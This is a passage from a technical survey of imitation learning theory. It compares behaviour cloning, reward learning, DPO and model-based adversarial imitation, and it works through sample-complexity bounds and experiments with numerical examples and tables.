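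For the larger class, suppose that the answer to every question is yes or no. A strict scheme accepts only "yes", and a lenient one accepts both. The strict scheme is the true one, so the expert always answers "yes". These demonstrations are also consistent with the lenient scheme, which allows a policy to answer "yes" to the questions in its training data and "no" to all others. That policy has the highest possible likelihood, but with 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally likely questions, it gets at most 1 per cent of answers right. This failure depends on how the learner breaks ties, because a policy that always answers "yes" has the same likelihood.

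The smaller class can fail even when maximum likelihood does not produce a tie. Suppose there is one question, and the expert always gives answer A. The first scheme accepts A and 99 other answers. The second scheme, which is the true one, accepts A and 100 answers that the first does not accept. The policy for the first scheme gives A with probability 1/100, and the policy for the second gives it with probability 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the first policy, and more data strengthens this choice. After 1,000 demonstrations, the first policy is about 21,000 times as likely as the second. That policy answers correctly one time in 100, although simply repeating A would be right every time. The class is misspecified because neither of its policies always answers A.

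The examples show that a small reward class alone gives no guarantee for training with log loss. Networks trained this way may still succeed on real exams, because a real network can represent policies outside the smaller class and its training may favour simple rules over arbitrary ones.

### A weighted vote among candidate rewards

The learner that Joshi and colleagues propose gives every candidate reward a weight of 1 and never commits to one of them. If the expert is always correct and each answer is either right or wrong, it repeats four steps:

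1. The learner gives the answer whose supporters, the candidates that accept it, have the largest total weight.
2. It then sees the expert's answer to the same question, but doesn't find out whether its own was correct.
3. Candidates that reject the expert's answer lose all their weight.
4. Candidates that accept the expert's answer but reject the learner's double their weight. The rest keep theirs.

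Suppose there are eight candidates, each with a weight of 1. Three accept only A, two accept only B, two accept both, and one accepts neither. Five candidates accept A and four accept B, so the learner answers A. If the expert answers B, the weights of the three that accept only A and the one that accepts neither drop to zero. The two that accept only B rise to a weight of 2 each, and the two that accept both stay at 1 each. The total weight falls from 8 to 6.

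The total weight of the candidates never rises. Doubling the weight of those that accept the expert's answer but not the learner's adds their current weight to the total. Those that accept the learner's answer but not the expert's lose all their weight, which is at least as large because the learner chose the answer with the most support. The true reward never loses weight, because the expert is always correct, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the initial total of |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|.

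With 1,000 candidates, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however many questions it answers. This guarantee depends on the doubling. For a plain majority vote among the candidates that have not yet contradicted the expert, Joshi and colleagues give an upper bound of 999 mistakes, and they construct a class of 1,000 candidates for which the vote makes at least 499.

To turn this into a policy, the program goes through the n demonstrations once and records the rule it used in each round. For each test question, the finished learner picks one of these rules at random. Every rule met its own question without having trained on it, so the expected error rate is at most log₂|R|/n. For 1,000 candidates and a tolerance of 0.01, about 1,000 demonstrations are enough. A version with confidence 1 − δ has a return gap of at most

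(16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / n,

which requires about 15,500 demonstrations for 95 per cent confidence. Neither bound depends on how many answers are possible or how many are correct. The expert may even choose which correct answer to show in response to the earlier ones, as long as the questions are independent draws.

If the expert sometimes gives worse answers than it could, the learner can't discard a candidate after one disagreement. It changes the weights by smaller factors instead, and the gap is of order

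√(Δ log|R| / n) + log|R| / n,

where Δ is a bound on how far the expert's average reward falls short of the best possible. For 1,000 candidates and a tolerance of 0.001, a perfect expert requires about 6,900 demonstrations, without constants. If the expert loses a tenth of the marks, the first term alone requires 690,000. Joshi and colleagues think that the 2007 method of Syed and Schapire would also work for these one-step tasks, but with a guarantee of order √(log|R|/n) even for a perfect expert. That would be 6.9 million demonstrations in this example.

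The result also extends to a learner that may submit k answers per question and is scored on the best one. With a perfect expert, the number of questions on which all k answers are wrong is at most the logarithm of |R| to the base k + 1. With nine answers per question and 1,000 candidate rewards, that is at most three questions.

All these figures measure data, not computing time. A straightforward implementation stores a weight for every candidate, and a reward network with a million 32-bit parameters can produce up to 2 to the power 32 million candidates. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for future work.

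### Small policy classes give small reward classes

When the expert is optimal, assuming a small policy class is stronger than assuming a small reward class, because a small policy class can always be converted into a small reward class. Each policy in Π defines a reward that is 1 for answers the policy gives with positive probability and 0 for all others, so there are at most |Π| rewards.

Running the weighted vote on these rewards produces a learner that, with probability at least 1 − ε, gives an answer the expert might have given. If the expert is optimal, every such answer has the highest true reward for the question. The learner loses at most one point on any other answer, so its gap is at most ε, even if the true reward is not in the constructed class. This requires on the order of log|Π|/ε demonstrations, the same as cloning with log loss.

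The reverse conversion is impossible. Suppose the learner knows that every answer to every question is correct. Then log|R| is zero, and the learner needs no data to earn the maximum reward, but it still can't reliably copy the expert. If there are 2n equally likely yes-or-no questions, n demonstrations cover at most half of them. The expert could have chosen either answer on the rest, so any prediction there is wrong half the time on average over the possible experts. This means the learner disagrees with the expert on at least a quarter of all questions on average, and a larger n doesn't help if the number of questions grows with it. A method that works for every small reward class therefore can't work by copying the expert.

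The conversion from policies to rewards fails if the expert makes random mistakes. Suppose the expert answers a question correctly 90 per cent of the time and gives a particular wrong answer otherwise. The constructed reward gives both answers full marks, so a learner could maximise it by always giving the wrong one. Cloning would reproduce the expert's frequencies and be right about 90 per cent of the time.

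### Whether rewards are simpler in practice

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each action just adds a token to the text. Because this effect is known, the whole answer can count as one action, and the results for one-step tasks apply. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked whether simple rewards explain a common finding in the training of these models. Their data were comparisons, in which an annotator picks the better of two answers, but they argue that the same reasoning holds for demonstrations.

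Developers can use comparisons in two ways. The two-stage method fits a reward model to the annotators' choices, then trains the policy on that reward by reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the policy's probability of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones. The two-stage method usually gives better results, which is puzzling because the reward model comes from the same comparisons and can't contain more information than they do. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods return the same policy under idealised conditions, where optimisation is exact and the reward class consists of the log-probabilities that the policies in Π give to whole answers.

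The two-stage method still did better when models were trained to summarise text, although both methods used the same data, starting model and optimiser. In the two-stage method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new comparison for DPO. GPT-4o judged the results, and the two-stage method's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, whether the models trained on all of the comparisons or a small fraction of them.

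Their explanation is that a network can learn a simple reward from fewer examples than a complicated policy, even if both networks are the same size. Reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Suppose there are a million policies but only ten simple rewards, each with one optimal policy. The direct method chooses among a million policies, while the two-stage method in effect chooses among ten. The natural logarithms of these two numbers are 13.8 and 2.3.

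Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference in complexity with a maze. A few routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall are enough to learn the reward, but learning the policy directly requires data on the best direction in every cell. In principle a reward determines its optimal policy, but working out that policy means solving a reinforcement learning problem. The numbers from which a language model computes its next-token probabilities act as action-values, so a model that learns them directly has to learn the result of planning as well as the goal.

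If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when the reward is no simpler than the policy. When the researchers limited summaries to two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan, the two-stage method gained only about one point. When they instead scored summaries by how many words each shared, in order, with a reference summary written by a person, the second stage brought no improvement. To compute this reward, a model in effect has to memorise the reference summaries, and it could then just write them out. The results fit other explanations less well. For example, if extra samples made optimisation easier, nearly tripling the number of texts for which the policy wrote new summaries should have helped, but it barely did.

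The predictions held, but all the tests used summarisation, and shortening the summaries also limits how much any method can improve them. Swamy and colleagues found that a policy's log-probabilities ranked new pairs of answers less accurately than a separate reward model did, and attributed this to the policy having to learn a more complex object. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) directly challenge this part of the explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, where they prove that a policy can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them.

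A policy's implied reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting model. Every correct answer can score δ higher than every wrong one even if training raises the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most e^(δ/β), which is about 2.7 when δ and β are both 0.1. A model that started with one correct answer in a million attempts may then produce only 2.7 in a million, even though its implied reward ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

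Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes through a network that visit each point exactly once and are easy to check but hard to find. The trained policy ranked 99.3 per cent of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the 98.0 per cent of a separate reward model, but generated no correct routes. They instead attribute the usual gap in ranking to wording, because raising a policy's implied reward for one answer may leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged or lower it. In their experiments with six language models, separate reward models did better on paraphrased or translated answers, whereas the implied rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

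This weakens the claim that policies rank badly because generation is hard, but it doesn't explain why two-stage training produced better summaries. The policy in the cycle experiment could recognise a correct route but not write one, so even a policy that ranks well may need a further stage of search or training. It is unclear whether that stage would succeed on a problem as hard as finding these routes.

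*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that either DPO or the two-stage method can outperform the other, even with unlimited data. If the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class lacks the optimal policy, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. In the reverse case, DPO has the advantage because the two-stage method optimises an incorrect reward.

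They also find that simple rewards help when data is limited and both classes are adequate. In their example, the reward is a weighted sum of d features, of which only k matter. DPO has an estimation error of at least order d/n after n comparisons. A reward learner that searches for the best k features has an error of order k log d/n, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 1,000 and k = 5, the numerators are 1,000 and 35. A learner that only penalises large weights is easier to compute, but the saving is less certain because its guarantee is of order √(k log d/n), which for these values is weaker than d/n once n exceeds about 29,000.

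### One known reward and a thousand junctions

In most tasks with several steps, the learner doesn't know in advance what its actions will do. Viano and colleagues prove that a small reward class is not enough in that case, even when the task has two steps and the class contains only one reward, so the learner knows the reward exactly.

The construction works like a road network. Each episode starts at a junction where the kart turns left or right. One road leads to a finish, which earns a point at the second step, and the other to a dead end, which earns nothing. The learner can tell finishes from dead ends and knows the reward for each, but doesn't know which road leads where. There is one common junction, where the correct turn is known, and X rare ones. An episode starts at each rare junction with probability q = 4ε/X, where ε is the tolerance. The correct turn at each rare junction can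 be left or right, so there are 2^X possible environments. The expert always makes the correct turn.

The learner has n rounds. In each one it chooses a policy, drives an episode and may ask the expert for the correct action in every state it visits. A given rare junction never comes up in these rounds with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Nothing else in the data depends on the correct turn there, so the learner has to guess, and its guess is wrong half the time on average over the possible environments. Adding up the X junctions gives an average return gap of at least

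X × q × ½ × (1 − q)ⁿ = 2ε(1 − q)ⁿ.

The factor (1 − q)ⁿ is at least 1 − nq, which is more than ½ if n is below X/(8ε). The average gap is then larger than ε, so the gap is larger than ε in at least one environment. Every algorithm therefore needs at least X/(8ε) rounds to guarantee a gap of at most ε.

With 1,000 rare junctions and a tolerance of 0.01, each junction comes up once in 25,000 episodes on average, and the bound is 12,500 rounds. The exact expression, 0.02 × 0.99996ⁿ, falls to 0.01 after about 17,300 rounds.

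Expert queries don't help because the learner can get the same information from a rollout. When it reaches a junction, it can ask the expert which road is correct, or take one and see whether it ends at a finish. Both methods identify the correct road in one visit. The learner is short of visits to junctions, and knowing what a finish is worth doesn't bring the kart to a new junction or show which road to take there.

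The one-step result doesn't contradict this, because the reward there applies directly to the learner's answer, so a candidate reward determines which answers are good. At a junction, the first action earns no reward itself, and its value depends on where the road leads. Joshi and colleagues point out that their method also covers tasks with several steps and deterministic but unknown dynamics, if each candidate specifies the dynamics as well as the reward. The class for the road network was small only because it left out the dynamics. Including them gives 2 to the power X candidates and raises log|R| from zero to 0.69X. Their bound then becomes of order X/ε demonstrations, which matches the lower bound up to a constant.

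### What the lower bound rules out

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all dynamics and needs only a polynomial number of both rollouts and expert queries in log|R|, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). In the road network, log|R| is zero and H is 2, but the number of rounds still grows in proportion to X. The theorem doesn't imply that a learner needs many demonstrations. The next table repeats the calculation for different kinds of access, again with 1,000 rare junctions and a tolerance of 0.01.

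| Access, with the reward known | Data needed for an average gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 17,300 demonstrations |
| Rollouts only | 17,300 rollouts, no expert data |
| Rollouts with expert queries | 17,300 rollouts, queries optional |
| Rollouts with resets to chosen junctions | 500 rollouts, no expert data |
| Known dynamics | None |

A demonstration, like a rollout, reveals the correct turn at one junction, so the first three rows are equal. Any mixture of the two also needs about 17,300 episodes in total. With resets, the learner can visit a new junction in every rollout, and it needs to know the correct turn at only half the junctions to reach the tolerance.

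So the theorem doesn't rule out reward learning from few demonstrations when the learner also has many rollouts or knows the dynamics. It also doesn't apply to language models that write text, as Viano and colleagues note, because the effect of adding a token is known. For a robot in an unfamiliar environment, a guarantee based on a small reward class must include the number of rollouts or rest on a further assumption. For example, the learner could have a class of candidate dynamics, or a class that contains the expert's action-value function, which shows the better turn at each junction. In the road network neither class would be small, because each would need a separate member for each of the 2^1,000 environments.

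## Reward learning when the dynamics are known or can be learned

A learner that knows both the reward and the dynamics of the road network needs no data. Usually a learner knows neither completely, so it has to narrow down the reward from demonstrations and get the dynamics from prior knowledge or rollouts. How much of each source it needs depends on the structure of the task.

### Copying where possible and planning elsewhere

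In tabular problems with a deterministic expert who may follow a different rule at each step, the worst-case gap of an offline learner is of order |S|H²/N. Known dynamics reduce the power of H. Rajaraman and colleagues showed this in 2020 with an algorithm called MIMIC-MD:

1. The program splits the demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. In every state that appears in the first half at the same step, the learner copies the expert's action.
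3. The program picks out the laps in the second half that visit a state missing from the first half. It records how often these laps reach each state from that point on, and with which action.
4. The learner chooses its actions in the missing states so that its own laps of this kind, computed from the known dynamics, reproduce these frequencies as closely as possible.

With 50 states, 100 steps and 50,000 demonstrations, the chance that a lap has reached a state missing from the demonstrations by step t is of order |S|t/N, which is 10 per cent at the last step. The bound for cloning assumes that the learner scores nothing after reaching such a state, which gives a loss of about 5 points per lap. MIMIC-MD only has to estimate the frequencies on these laps. Its error at step t is of order √(|S|/N) × √(|S|t/N), because the frequencies of rare events vary less from sample to sample. This error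 is 0.01 at the last step and sums to 0.67 points over the lap. For a lap of H steps, the sum is of order |S|H^1.5/N.

Plain reward matching has to match the frequencies on all laps, so it picks up more sampling noise than MIMIC-MD. It may also override a recorded action to reproduce a chance imbalance, which MIMIC-MD can't do because step 2 fixes the recorded actions. Maximum likelihood doesn't help choose actions in the missing states, because every policy that copies the recorded actions gives the demonstrations the same likelihood.

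MIMIC-MD also has plain matching's H√(|S|/N) guarantee, which requires fewer demonstrations when the tolerance is above √H (10 points in this example).

### Wrong guesses that partly cancel

In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), Rajaraman, Han and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on H^1.5 in the worst case, even with three states. They also showed that the optimisation problem in MIMIC-MD is solvable in polynomial time.

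Their main example has four states: a main road, a junction and two car parks. A kart follows the main road and has a 1/N chance of reaching the junction at each step. From there, a red road leads to one car park and a blue road to the other. The kart stays in the car park it reaches, and one of the two gives a point per step. The learner knows the map but not which car park gives points. The expert's choice at the junction depends on the step and follows no pattern.

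With N demonstrations, the junction is missing from the recordings at about 37 of 100 steps. Suppose the learner turns red half the time at those steps. The expert typically turns red at about three more or three fewer than half of them, so the learner's chance of ending up in the red car park is wrong by about 3/N. It would be wrong by 18/N if all the errors were in the same direction, but they partly cancel, and the remaining error grows with √H. Adding up this error over the steps of a lap gives H^1.5/N.

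Expert queries would not help in this example, because the learner reaches the junction as rarely as the expert does. But a wrong turn is also irreversible, which makes μ close to H, so the lower bound doesn't show how well a learner with known dynamics could do when mistakes are easy to correct.

The next table compares the known guarantees for |S| = 50, H = 100 and a gap of one point, ignoring constants and logarithms. For DAgger, it uses the rate that Rajaraman and colleagues proved under recoverability.

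| Learner | Episodes with the expert | μ = 2 | μ = 10 | μ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | \|S\|H²/ε | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Demonstrations and known dynamics | \|S\|H^1.5/ε | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Expert queries | μ\|S\|H/ε | 10,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |

Knowing the dynamics gives a better guarantee than querying the expert when μ is above √H, and a worse one when μ is below √H. Known dynamics and expert queries matter mainly when the expert follows a separate rule at each step. If the expert uses the same rule at every step and has three actions, behavior cloning with log loss needs only about 5,500 demonstrations.

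The four-state example also relies on an expert whose choices are unrelated to the reward. If the expert is optimal for the true reward, the gap on this task falls to order H log(NH)/N with probability 0.99. To match the expert at the end of the lap, the learner turns red at the junction in the same share of visits as the expert did across all recorded visits. This share is almost exactly right on average, so the average gap is small. The learner cannot beat an optimal expert, so the gap is never negative, and a small average therefore means that large gaps are rare.

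For any task with three states and a reward only at the last step, a more elaborate version of this argument gives a gap of order 1/N, up to logarithms, with no polynomial dependence on H. The method must construct a different policy for each state whose frequency it matches. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open whether a single policy can match the frequencies of all states, which would give a gap of order |S|H/N. By contrast, an optimal expert doesn't improve the worst-case rate for a learner that has demonstrations but doesn't know the dynamics.

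### Replaying the expert in a simulator

MIMIC-MD looks up whether a state has occurred before, which is useless if the states are camera images that never repeat exactly. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* replaces the lookup with a score between 0 and 1 for how reliably a cloned policy predicts the expert's action in a state. The cloned policy then drives many laps in a simulator. The program estimates the expert's averages by combining these laps with demonstrations that the cloned policy didn't train on.

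At each step, the weight of a simulated lap is the product of its scores so far. After three states that each score 0.9, the weight is 0.73. Each held-out demonstration is weighted by one minus the corresponding product, so the demonstrations count most where the cloned policy is unreliable. The learner then matches the combined averages in the usual reward game.

In the earlier example, 55 of 100 demonstrations ended in state B by chance, and a matching learner copied the imbalance. The cloned policy has learned the expert's action in both states, so about half of its simulated laps end in B. The learner then gains almost nothing by deviating from the expert's action.

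The tabular guarantee is again the smaller of H^1.5/N and H/√N, ignoring factors that depend on the number of states. With linear function approximation on d features, the gap is of order H^1.5 d^1.25/N. Replay estimation also improved the learned policies on several continuous control tasks, across a range of dataset sizes. Training one policy by cloning and another by matching, then keeping the better one, would not give the same guarantee, because a single task can include both situations where cloning fails and situations where matching fails.

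### Paying for the dynamics with rollouts

MIMIC-MD still works if its dynamics are only approximately right, so a learner can try to estimate them. Xu and three co-authors did this with MB-TAIL in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (2023). According to Li and colleagues, MB-TAIL needs |S|H^1.5/ε demonstrations, the same as with known dynamics, and H³|S|²|A|/ε² rollouts. In another passage they give the rollouts with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², but the two are equal at a tolerance of one point (ε = 1).

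With three actions and the numbers in the table, this comes to 50,000 demonstrations and 7.5 billion rollouts. If μ is 100, DAgger needs 450,000 more episodes with the expert, so saving each of those episodes takes about 17,000 rollouts. If μ is 2, DAgger needs fewer of both. A reinforcement learner that could see the true reward would need about 150 million rollouts, according to a rate that Rajaraman and colleagues quote. These are worst-case guarantees without constants, and a practical method may need far less, but they show that demonstrations and rollouts do not trade one for one.

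### Linear rewards and dynamics

Bounds that grow with the number of states become too large to be useful in large problems. A linear Markov decision process avoids this by assuming d known features of each state and action. The reward and the probability of each next state are each a weighted sum of these features. We can picture each action as leading, with known probabilities, to one of d hidden situations, such as "sliding towards the outer edge". The learner only has to find out the reward for each situation and the probabilities of the states that follow it.

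Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher studied such tasks in *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without Exploration Assumptions* (2024). According to Li and colleagues' summary, the method needs H²d/ε² demonstrations and H⁴d³/ε² rollouts. For d = 10, H = 100 and a tolerance ε of 10 points, this is 1,000 demonstrations and a billion rollouts, regardless of the number of states.

Linear structure also helps DAgger if the expert is optimal. The expert's action in each state is then the one with the highest linear score, so the set of possible rules for one step has log-size d, up to logarithmic factors. The log-loss bound for DAgger becomes μHd/ε, or 200 labelled laps for μ = 2 and 10,000 for μ = 100. Reward learning therefore needs less from the expert here only if a mistake loses a lot of reward.

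Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) considered demonstrations that show the expert's states but not its actions, in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. Cloning can't use such recordings directly, because they contain no actions to predict. Future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, so 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the horizon. Li and colleagues report these rates for the method, with W for a scale constant:

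| Data | Enough for the method | Necessary for any method |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | W²/((1 − γ)²ε²) | W²/((1 − γ)²ε²) |
| Rollouts | d³/((1 − γ)^4.5 ε²) | d/((1 − γ)²ε²) |

The number of demonstrations is optimal up to constants and logarithmic factors. The number of rollouts that reward learning needs is known much less precisely, since the two bounds on it differ by a factor of ten million when d = 10 and γ = 0.99.

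### General classes of rewards and dynamics

Further results drop the linear structure and assume only that the true reward belongs to a class R and that a second class captures what the learner must know about the dynamics. OPT-AIL, a 2024 method by Xu and co-authors, uses a set of candidate action-value functions as the second class. It needs H² log|R|/ε² demonstrations. Its number of rollouts grows with H⁴/ε², the log-sizes of both classes, and a measure of how hard the environment is to explore.

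Li and colleagues instead use a class P of candidate dynamics. Their algorithm, MB-AIL (model-based adversarial imitation learning), repeats four steps for K rounds:

1. The current policy drives one lap, and the program adds it to the collected rollouts.
2. A no-regret algorithm chooses a reward from R on which the demonstrations score well and the learner's laps so far score badly.
3. The program keeps every candidate model in P that explains the rollouts almost as well as the best one.
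4. It looks for the policy and remaining model that together predict the highest return on the chosen reward, and this policy drives in the next round.

Step 4 makes the learner explore. If a policy looks best only because one of the remaining models is wrong, driving with it tends to produce data that contradict that model. The final learner picks one of the K policies at random.

If the total reward of a lap is at most one, the number of demonstrations is of order

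V log|R| / ε² + log|R| / ε,

where V is the largest variance of the expert's total reward from lap to lap under any candidate in R. The number of rollouts is of order

σ² (d_E log|P| + log|R|) / ε² + (d_E log|P| + log|R|) / ε + 1/ε².

Here σ² is the largest variance for any policy the learner may use. The eluder dimension, d_E, is the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which some model can be wrong about the last pair after being nearly right about all earlier ones.

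If R contains only the true reward, log|R| is zero and the learner needs no demonstrations. The number of rollouts still depends on log|P|, which is 693 for the road network with 1,000 unknown junctions. The bound is therefore consistent with the two-step lower bound of Viano and colleagues.

### What the variance measures

The variance in the bounds for cloning comes only from the expert's random choices. A reward-matching learner has to estimate the expert's average reward, and randomness in the environment also affects that estimate. If a deterministic expert drives on a track with random gusts of wind, cloning can learn its actions without knowing how often the wind blows, but MB-AIL has to average over the gusts.

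Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rewards, and the policy class contains every table that assigns one of three actions to each of 1,000 states, so its log-size is 1,099. The expert is deterministic, and a lap earns at most one point. The last two columns differ in how much the expert's total reward varies between laps. The figures again omit constants and confidence terms.

| Tolerance | Cloning | MB-AIL, standard deviation 0.5 | MB-AIL, standard deviation 0.05 |
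|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110,000 | 18,000 | 860 |
| 0.001 | 1.1 million | 1.7 million | 24,000 |

With the largest possible variation, MB-AIL has the advantage only at the looser tolerance. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it is well ahead in both rows. But the variation must be this small for every candidate reward, not just the true one, so a single candidate that rewards a chance outcome can raise the bound.

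Li and colleagues also prove lower bounds of order σ²/ε² for demonstrations and σ² log²|P| e^(−N)/ε² for rollouts, where N is the number of demonstrations. They conclude that MB-AIL uses close to the minimum number of rollouts when demonstrations are scarce. However, the rollout bound shrinks exponentially with N. For ε = 0.004, σ² = 0.25 and log|P| = 50, ignoring constants, it falls below one at 18 demonstrations, while the demonstration bound is about 15,600. The rollout bound is therefore almost uninformative once a learner has enough demonstrations to reach the tolerance ε.

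### Tests on robots and a grid

The practical version of MB-AIL uses neural networks for the policy and the reward, and seven more as models of the dynamics. Li and colleagues tested it on three simulated robots in the physics program MuJoCo, with 64 demonstrations each. These are average returns over three runs:

| Robot | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
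| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

MB-AIL was much better than the other methods on Humanoid, the most complex robot, and about equal to OPT-AIL on the other two. It reached its best performance after 60,000 to 120,000 environment steps, compared with 210,000 to 320,000 for OPT-AIL. This supports the idea that fitting a model reduces the number of rollouts needed.

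The comparison with cloning is less convincing because the cloned policy had two layers of 256 units, a smaller network than MB-AIL's policy. When Li and colleagues reduced MB-AIL's policy network from 1,024 to 256 units per layer, its return on Walker2d dropped from 4,170 to 705, so the smaller network may also have limited cloning. Halving the reward network to 128 units made little difference, with a return of 4,110. That fits the assumption that rewards are simpler than policies, although network size only roughly measures how rich a function class is.

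A second experiment varied the reward class directly. An agent moved for 20 steps on a nine-by-nine grid with a reward in one corner, and it learned from a single demonstration. Its moves sometimes went in the wrong direction. When the learned reward could differ in every cell, reward learning did about as well as cloning. When the learned reward had to be constant over larger blocks of cells, reward learning did much better and came close to the best possible return.

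The reward learner in this test simply gave itself a point for each state-action pair in the demonstration. It wasn't MB-AIL, so the experiment supports the role of the reward class but not the algorithm's exact bound. Both learners improved as the moves became more predictable, and the reward learner did better throughout. Its performance held up when the researchers gave it false dynamics for a few cells but declined as they falsified more.

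### Entropy and the choice between many rewards

The results so far let the learner match the expert without finding out which reward the expert pursues. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a version that can often identify it. They assume known dynamics, and add β times the entropy of the policy's choices to the return. Entropy is a measure of randomness. For each reward there is then exactly one best policy, called soft-optimal, which takes action a in state s with probability

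exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β),

where Q and V are the optimal action-value and state value, including the entropy bonus. For finitely many actions, this policy makes cheap mistakes fairly often and expensive ones very rarely.

Suppose each lap has one fork, β is 1, and the reward is w for turning left and zero for turning right. The soft-optimal policy turns left with probability e^w/(1 + e^w). An expert who turns left on 75 per cent of laps is soft-optimal for w = 1.1, since e^1.1 is about 3. A reward of zero no longer explains this behaviour, because its only soft-optimal policy turns left half the time. Doubling w to 2.2 raises the probability of turning left to 90 per cent.

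Some ambiguity remains. If the right road also has an unknown reward, the learner can find only the difference between the two rewards, since adding the same constant to both has no effect. With linear rewards, two sets of weights produce the same laps exactly when they differ along a direction in which the loss is completely flat. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that these flat directions are the same for every reward in the class and extend earlier results on identifiability to continuous states and actions. A direction can be flat because of the training environment. For example, if the track has no puddles, the learner can't tell from the demonstrations how the expert values them, and it may drive badly if it reuses the reward on a wet track.

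### When reward learning and cloning are the same calculation

To fit the reward, the method looks for weights under which the recorded laps fall least short of the best possible regularised return. At the fork, the best possible return is log(1 + e^w), and the recorded laps earn 0.75w on average. The learner therefore minimises

log(1 + e^w) − 0.75w.

The average log loss of the soft-optimal policy on the same recordings is also log(1 + e^w) − 0.75w, so fitting the reward and maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions are the same problem in this example. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this holds, up to the factor β, for any reward class when the dynamics are deterministic. Conversely, log-loss cloning with a policy class is equivalent to this form of reward learning if each candidate reward is β times the log-probability that a policy in the class gives to an action, even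 when the dynamics are random.

For other reward classes, random dynamics add a term that depends on chance outcomes. Suppose the left road leads to a fast or a slow lane by chance, and the fast lane comes up too often in the recordings. Reward fitting attributes some of this excess to the expert's preferences. Maximum likelihood avoids this error because it scores only the actions. The extra term averages out to zero with unlimited data but not in a finite sample. Reward fitting stays convex, however, while maximum likelihood over rewards is no longer convex in general with random dynamics, and it is unclear whether it can be solved efficiently.

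### What a rate of d/n implies

If the reward is linear with d weights, the dynamics are deterministic, and the expert is soft-optimal for a reward in the class, then the fitted policy's KL divergence from the expert is of order d/n after n demonstrations. This divergence is the log of the ratio of a lap's probability under the expert to its probability under the learner, averaged over the expert's laps. Earlier results for inverse reinforcement learning, including Syed and Schapire's, had errors that shrink only as 1/√n.

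The squared error in the weights shrinks at the same rate, if each direction counts in proportion to how strongly it affects the loss. No method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor, even if it already knows the expert's weights approximately. With random dynamics, the upper bound can have a larger number in place of d. The theorem also requires a minimum number of demonstrations, which rises when β is small or the loss is nearly flat in some direction.

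The divergence shrinks as 1/n, but the bound on the return gap shrinks only as 1/√n. A soft-optimal expert is stochastic, and for stochastic experts the bound of Foster and colleagues turns a divergence of d/n into a return gap of order √(σ²d/n), where σ² is the variance due to the expert's own choices.

Cloning has the same rate of d/n if the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities is linear in d features, up to normalisation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore conclude that the choice between cloning and reward learning depends on whether the expert's policy or reward is simpler to describe. For the kart, with two reward weights and 1,425 controller inputs, the bound for reward learning would be about 700 times smaller if both classes contained the expert. But if an expert always swerves at one bend out of habit, the policy may be easy to describe but not soft-optimal for any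 reward in the class. In that case, cloning is the better choice.

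## Learning with a class of value functions

A learner can also model the expert's action-value function, Q^E, instead of its policy or reward. Viano and colleagues prove that a small class of candidate functions containing Q^E is enough for a learner that can query the expert, but can be almost useless to an offline learner. They conclude that expert queries reduce what the learner must be able to represent, which is a different benefit from the smaller power of H in the classical analysis of DAgger.

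### What a value function leaves out

A reward doesn't show where actions lead, so knowing it did not help at the thousand unfamiliar junctions. Q^E does reflect where actions lead, because it gives a higher value to the road to the finish. A policy specifies details that may not affect the return, such as which of two equally good actions the expert prefers.

Viano and colleagues illustrate this with observations that contain irrelevant noise, like a robot's camera images with a television in the background. Their task has two steps and three actions. At the first step, the robot observes a string of n bits. A fixed rule computes a hidden state, 0 or 1, from the string, and the rest of the string is noise. Actions 0 and 1 are safe, but action 2 leads to a state where no action earns a reward. After a safe action, action 0 earns 1 point at the second step and action 1 earns half a point.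 The expert's first action equals the hidden state, and its second is always action 1, so it earns half a point.

The learner doesn't know the rule, which could be any function that gives 0 for exactly half of the strings. A policy class that contains the expert for every rule needs a separate policy for each one, so its log-size is at least 0.69 × (2ⁿ − n − 1), or about 727,000 for 20 bits. But Q^E is the same for every rule. At the first step it is ½ for both safe actions and 0 for the unsafe one, whatever the string. A class with two adjustable numbers contains this function, and 90,000 functions (a log-size of 11.4) are enough to approximate the whole class to within 0.01.

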